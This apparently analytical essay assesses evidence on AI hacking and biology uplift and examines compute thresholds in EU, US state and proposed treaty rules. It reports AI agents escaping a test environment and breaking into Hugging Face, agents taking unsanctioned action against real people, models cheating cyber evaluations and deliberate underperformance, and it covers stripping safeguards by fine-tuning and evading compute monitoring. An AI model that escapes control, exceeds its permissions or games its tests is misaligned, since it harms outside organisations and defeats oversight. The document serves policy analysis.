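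Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions contains a serious flaw. A model recognises the flaw 90% of the time when shown that function, and wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of the sound ones. The model would score 90% on a test that used only the faulty function. If it went through the whole program, it would raise about 500 false alarms and at most one true alarm, and someone would have to check them all.

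Some flaws are easier to check than others. If a flaw makes a program crash, a model can confirm it by running the program. A cheap model that checks its own findings this way could do much of the search by brute force. The same 5% error rate would be far more serious for a flaw that appears only in a complicated setup that the attacker can't copy.

A test by the Israeli firm A Security falls between these two kinds of task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the firm planted 14 flaws in each of several purpose-built web applications and gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 found 86%. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

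One strength of the test is that the applications were new, so no model could have seen them in training. But the leads had already narrowed the search, and the quoted costs leave out the work of producing those leads. The models also ran inside A Security's own system of four AI agents, so the firm had a commercial interest in showing that its system works well with cheap models. The result is good evidence that open models can investigate a suspected flaw as well as some closed models can, but much weaker evidence that they can find flaws to investigate.

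A test on real software has the opposite problem, because the model's training data may include information about the flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the security firm Irregular found that memorised code had contributed to about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs it examined. A model that has memorised a program's repaired code can identify the flaw in the old version without being able to find new flaws. The problem is not limited to open models, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

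GLM-5.3 did less well at attacks with several stages, completing 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios. The evaluation company Vals found a narrower gap when it tested models on two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax, which was relaying a report in *WIRED*. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. On these figures, an attacker could make about 6 to 23 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

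None of these open models is small in training compute, the measure that matters for decentralised pre-training. They are among the best products of well-funded companies, and efficient design and low prices make them cheap to run. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports growing concern among researchers about cheaper models in general. But a low price per token does not imply a small training run, and a result for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does not carry over to a model like Covenant-72B.

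### Break-ins by laboratories' own models

In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI agents in a July cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. No outside attacker was involved. METR, an independent evaluation group that investigated the break-in, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. During a routine AISI test, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on.

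These cases remove some of the doubt that simulations leave. Hugging Face's network was real, so the danger level for break-ins of that kind is no higher than the ability of OpenAI's models in mid-2026. It could be much lower, but the incidents cannot show by how much, because the laboratories were running their newest models and nobody repeated the attack with a weaker one.

This record does not show that only leading models are dangerous. Laboratories run very large numbers of agents on hacking tasks, often with the safeguards off, so accidents have many chances to happen. They also keep detailed logs, so they can tell afterwards which model did what. A criminal who uses a downloaded model keeps the logs private, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

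The effect on the record can be large. If investigators can name the model in 90% of incidents at laboratories but only 5% of attacks by outsiders, ten laboratory incidents produce nine entries and twenty outside attacks produce one. Laboratories then look nine times as dangerous, although outsiders caused twice as many incidents. These numbers are invented, but investigators surely do identify the model less often in outside attacks. In early December, for example, Engadget reported that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had been down for days after an "AI-powered hack", but did not name the model.

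There are some reports of deliberate attacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic described as almost entirely the work of AI, and reports from August 2026 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments and argues for more spending on them, so readers should treat its account of the trend with some caution. In 2026, researchers also built prototype self-spreading software driven by open-weight models, which suggests that automated attacks do not require access to a closed model.

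Unlike a deliberate attack, the laboratory break-in at Hugging Face was also a failure of control, because OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack the company. In a deliberate attack, the attacker supplies the intent, so the model needs only the ability. A weaker model that would never attack anyone unprompted could still do so on request, especially if its safeguards are easy to remove.

Open models have helped defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. A defender's model can be useful even if it is weaker than the attacker's, because it has access to the victim's own systems and records. But Hugging Face is full of AI engineers, and a hospital with the same model might not have anyone who could use it in time.

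### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology has no safe equivalent of a simulated network, and a model cannot do the physical work by itself. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 models. Of the participants with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

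If the two groups were nearly equal in size, this corresponds to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two rates, so the trial is consistent with AI help cutting the completion rate by four fifths or nearly tripling it.

A trial of this size would probably have missed even a large effect. If AI help really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had only a little over a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To raise that chance to the usual 80%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had.

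Hong and colleagues got more information from the data by analyzing individual tasks, which many more participants completed. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the result counts as null because the interval also includes no benefit and a small disadvantage.

The upper end of the interval makes a fivefold or tenfold improvement on a typical task very unlikely for these models and participants. The trial is good evidence that models could not yet turn novices into competent laboratory workers, although some people had inferred from high scores on written biology tests that they could. More than 90% of the participants failed to complete the sequence, with or without AI.

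But even a modest benefit per task could add up over a long procedure. If AI help makes success 1.4 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, completing all three becomes

1.4³ ≈ 2.7

times as likely. At the upper limit of 2.62 it would be about 18 times as likely, and at the lower limit of 0.74 less than half as likely. The completion rates show no sign of an 18-fold effect, and a 2.7-fold effect only just fits inside the rough interval for their ratio. The trial was too small to say much more than that.

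It also cannot show what a different kind of person would achieve, such as an attacker who has some laboratory training, works in a group or keeps trying for a year. AI could help such people less, because they already know what it would tell them, or more, because they can recognise and act on good advice.

The trial's other limitation is the age of its models, which date from about the time OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The trial did not confirm that judgement, but it did not refute it either, because a 1.4-fold benefit might well count as the meaningful help that High requires. The leading models have since become much better at written biology tests. These gains may have changed little for novices if written scores translate poorly into laboratory skill, as the trial suggests, but the trial cannot show this because it tested only earlier models.

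## Compute thresholds in laws and proposals

Neither the cyber tests nor the laboratory trial shows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Several governments have still written compute thresholds into law, because compute is one of the few things a regulator can know about a model before training. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer, and whoever sets one has to guess where danger might begin.

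### Where the lines are

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first threshold deliberately high, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to notify the US government about models trained with more compute than that, and report how they protected the parameters and the results of their safety tests. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that large. The European Union's AI Act set a threshold ten times lower, which GPT-4 and a few other existing models had probably exceeded. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later used 10²⁶ again.

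A draft treaty from MIRI has by far the lowest thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²² FLOP.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | What counts towards it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
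| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Compute used to train the model | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | All training before release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (guideline) | The same | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Original training plus later training | In force |
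| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Training compute | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training; monitoring above 10²² | Each training run | Proposal |

A model above the EU's 10²⁵ compute threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this category, based on factors such as its number of users and the quality of its training data. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Amendments to the Act in July 2026 postponed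 some other duties but not these (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. EU law still partly covers it, because the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language. Providers of such models must meet basic duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy, although PPC Land reports that models under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from some of them. The 10²³ threshold does not distinguish dangerous models from others, since The Stack reports that Epoch AI had already found at least 201 models above it. Under the treaty, Covenant-72B would have needed advance approval, and a run about twice as large would have been illegal.

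The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk separates two models of nearly equal ability. Kimi K2.5, trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below it, while Grok 4, which scores about the same on Epoch's index, used about 50 times the threshold. The Commission could still classify Kimi K2.5 as a systemic-risk model under its other criteria.

The executive order's compute threshold for biology was 1,000 times lower than its general one. The larger version of Evo 2 would have exceeded the biology threshold about 22-fold, but Evo 1, which King and colleagues also used to design bacteriophages, took only about an eighth of the threshold amount, and AlphaFold took a thousandth. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in this field, because evidence on how ability grows with compute is scarce and a threshold low enough to cover the specialised tools would apply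 to a great many developers.

### What happens when someone modifies a model

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because the research linking compute to performance measures pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and regulators could not practically re-measure every fine-tuned version. The argument that fine-tuning adds little is weaker now than it was in 2024, since DeepSeek-R1's post-training added about a fifth to its compute and reasoning techniques have made post-training much more valuable. The EU's broader count therefore seems wiser, though it is harder to check.

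The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that this threshold applies only to outsiders, because any further training by the original provider remains part of the same model. An outsider who exceeds this threshold normally has duties only for the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the outsider takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

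SB 53 instead counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original training. It places duties on developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so someone who lightly fine-tunes a very large open model would apparently have no duties under it. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a separate threshold for modifications. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a new covered model.

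Suppose a small group fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 1 billion tokens. The model uses about 37 billion parameters on each token, so the run takes

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about 1/15,000 of the original training. The table shows how much post-training the group could do before each rule applied.

| Rule | Added compute in FLOP | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
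| Treaty, monitoring | 10²² | 45 billion |
| Treaty, post-training ban | 10²³ | 450 billion |
| EU, one third of the original | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| SB 53, total of 10²⁶ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | 440 trillion |

The group's compute is 45 times below even the lowest threshold. OpenAI needed only a little extra training to stop gpt-oss from refusing dangerous requests, so a group that only wants to remove safeguards could stay far below every threshold. If the original model already has a dangerous ability, limiting added compute does almost nothing to keep that ability from anyone who downloads the model.

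The EU's proportion also lets outsiders add a large amount of compute to very large models without becoming providers. If a company published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an outsider could add nearly 1.7 × 10²⁶, more than most models take in total. Freshfields notes that outsiders who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a third of 10²⁵ as the limit for a systemic-risk model. In this example, their limit would be 50 times lower than that of someone who knew the true figure.

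### Why the treaty's lines are so low

The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Nobody knows how much compute would be too much, either. Because they think too high a threshold could lead to human extinction, they set theirs slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which they considered near the state of the art in 2025 and which had not proved catastrophic. This leaves some margin in case better algorithms make models more capable for the same compute.

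They also want to stop training before a dangerous model exists. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe when run, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which is much more invasive. They set a separate limit on post-training because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. Governments can't recall released weights, but they might prevent anyone from improving these models substantially. DeepSeek-R1's post-training used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have been about seven times the limit.

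To enforce the limits, the treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

The limit on chips is partly a defence against distributed training. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work on the same task over a network, so the Covenant network would have counted as one cluster. Even a single participant would probably have been over the limit, because Lidin and colleagues expected each to have at least eight B200s, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility, who would first check all the code and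 data. A project that strangers can join from anywhere has no such facility, so the treaty's monitored band would in practice ban open decentralised training.

It is less clear whether the coalition could enforce this. Eight clusters just under the limit, secretly linked over the internet, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months if they lost no time to slow communication. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. To make such schemes harder, they also limit each cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Standard training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a cluster at that limit could hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. Splitting a larger model between sites, as Pluralis does, would get around the memory limit.

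The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors need to find falls at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would have to become a limit of one after

ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

and would eventually cover home computers. Scher and his co-authors think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. The treaty therefore depends at least as much on its research ban as on its compute lines.

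Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that under the treaty people would forgo useful capabilities, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their surveillance powers. Anyone could still run existing models, and the treaty allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But researchers could use only approved methods in any run above 10²² FLOP, which is less than half of what each *Deep Ignorance* model took. Scher and his co-authors say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they defend this restriction only because they consider the alternative far worse.

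The policy writer Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that attempts to control AI models could resemble the war on drugs and push development out of sight. He wrote before the treaty existed, but his warning fits it better than the milder laws he was discussing. He also noted that most universities have at most a few hundred chips, shared by the whole faculty. The treaty would require many of those collections to move into monitored facilities. It would be reasonable to accept these drawbacks if a slightly larger run had a real chance of ending in extinction, but very hard to justify them if the danger is mainly misuse that better defences could reduce.

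### Objections to fixed lines

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of the first point. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict risk, but each link is imperfect. They think Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. They would use compute only to select models for a closer look, and then use capability tests and risk assessments to determine what the developer has to do.

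Compute is well suited to legal thresholds because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and a developer usually cannot reduce it without making the model worse. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. A fairly optimistic 2024 estimate put the cost at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. Other laws use similar filters, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

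This is a good defence against the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because later tests can clear them, but a much weaker one when the threshold misses a dangerous model, which may never be tested. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually. They also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model match others that had used orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning models that appeared soon afterwards saved about a factor of ten in pre-training compute, so this now looks too confident.

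Ball objects that a fixed compute threshold becomes wrong in two opposite ways. As compute gets cheaper, the threshold covers more and more small developers unless governments raise it. But developers also learn to get more from the same compute, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those that first caused concern. As an example, he says that 18 months after GPT-4, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks.

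The EU's line shows how far apart these pressures can pull. If the 10²⁵ figure of 2023 had fallen threefold a year to follow a fixed capability, by 2026 it would have reached

10²⁵ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

which is slightly less than Covenant-72B used. If it had risen fivefold a year with the largest runs, it would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷. The lower line would have treated Covenant-72B as a systemic risk, although it is much weaker than GPT-4. The higher one would have left out Grok 4.

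In Europe, the pressure is to raise the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to increase it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. Heim and Koessler read the Act as targeting a changing group of models, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. On that reading, the Act targets the frontier, in Toner's sense, while the treaty targets a fixed level of capability.

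Decentralised training adds the problem of detection. Splitting a run among many sites does not reduce its total compute, so a threshold such as the EU's still applies in principle. But Ansari points out that the existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them. Rules for individual facilities are easier to avoid. Ball describes proposals to make data centres identify customers who use enough compute to train a large model, and observes that an evader could learn from them exactly how small each piece has to be. Executive Order 14110 also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, at 10²⁰ operations per second. The minimum equipment for a Covenant participant, eight B200s, is more than 5,000 times slower than that.

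In 2024, Ball did not know whether training across facilities with different owners would ever work. It now does, but only far below the legal thresholds. In Transformer, Heim and Pilz argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, so governments can watch their chip purchases, and cloud companies can share information about customers who split a run between them. This argument is convincing for runs at the American thresholds, since Rahman estimates that the hardware for a distributed run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost nearly $4 billion, but not for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the hardware costs about $2 million. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could weaken the argument, because this kind of training depends less on the large facilities and new fibre-optic cables that make a distributed run easy to spot.

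### Which rules could reach a decentralised project

A compute threshold that rises with the frontier would probably never cover a decentralised training run. If the largest decentralised runs grow fivefold a year from Covenant-72B, one will pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028 and 10²⁶ in mid-2029, but a threshold that also rises fivefold a year will stay just as far ahead. SB 1047's threshold would have risen more slowly. Hyperdimensional explains that later versions of the bill covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million, so the compute needed to qualify would have risen as chips became cheaper. The cost requirement would exclude every decentralised project so far.

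Rules for large companies don't cover distributed projects run by small contributors either. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This makes sense if danger depends on being first to develop a capability, because those companies have the newest models and can afford the tests. But a network of small contributors could exceed the compute threshold even if none of them had much revenue.

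Capability tests work on models of any size and are the most direct way to find one that is more dangerous than expected from its compute. Heim and Koessler warn that the tests are expensive, that a model's failure on a test does not prove it lacks the ability, and that a company could make its model underperform on purpose. Tests are also possible only after at least some training. Anyone can test a decentralised project's parameters once they are published, but by then they cannot be recalled. To act before then, a government would need to test earlier versions during the training run and have someone it could order to stop.

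Under EU law, the provider of a jointly developed model is typically the group's coordinator, or sometimes the group itself, according to Freshfields. For Covenant-72B, the provider would presumably be the company behind it, and Pluralis could probably have stopped its own run. The rule would be much harder to apply to the network that Long describes, where no company holds a complete copy of the model and the participants may be anonymous. Governments would then have to target the people and companies that supply the chips, as the treaty's limit on clusters would.

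Investing in defences does not require finding the project. Ball wants governments to build the institutions and skills to cope with AI they do not control, much as Toner wants them to use the adaptation buffer. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence, and that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have capable models before defenders finish the repairs. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing support their point about timing. Still, screening DNA orders or fixing a hospital's software helps against a misused model, regardless of who trained it or how much compute that took. These measures would help much less against a model that acts on its own and that nobody can switch off.
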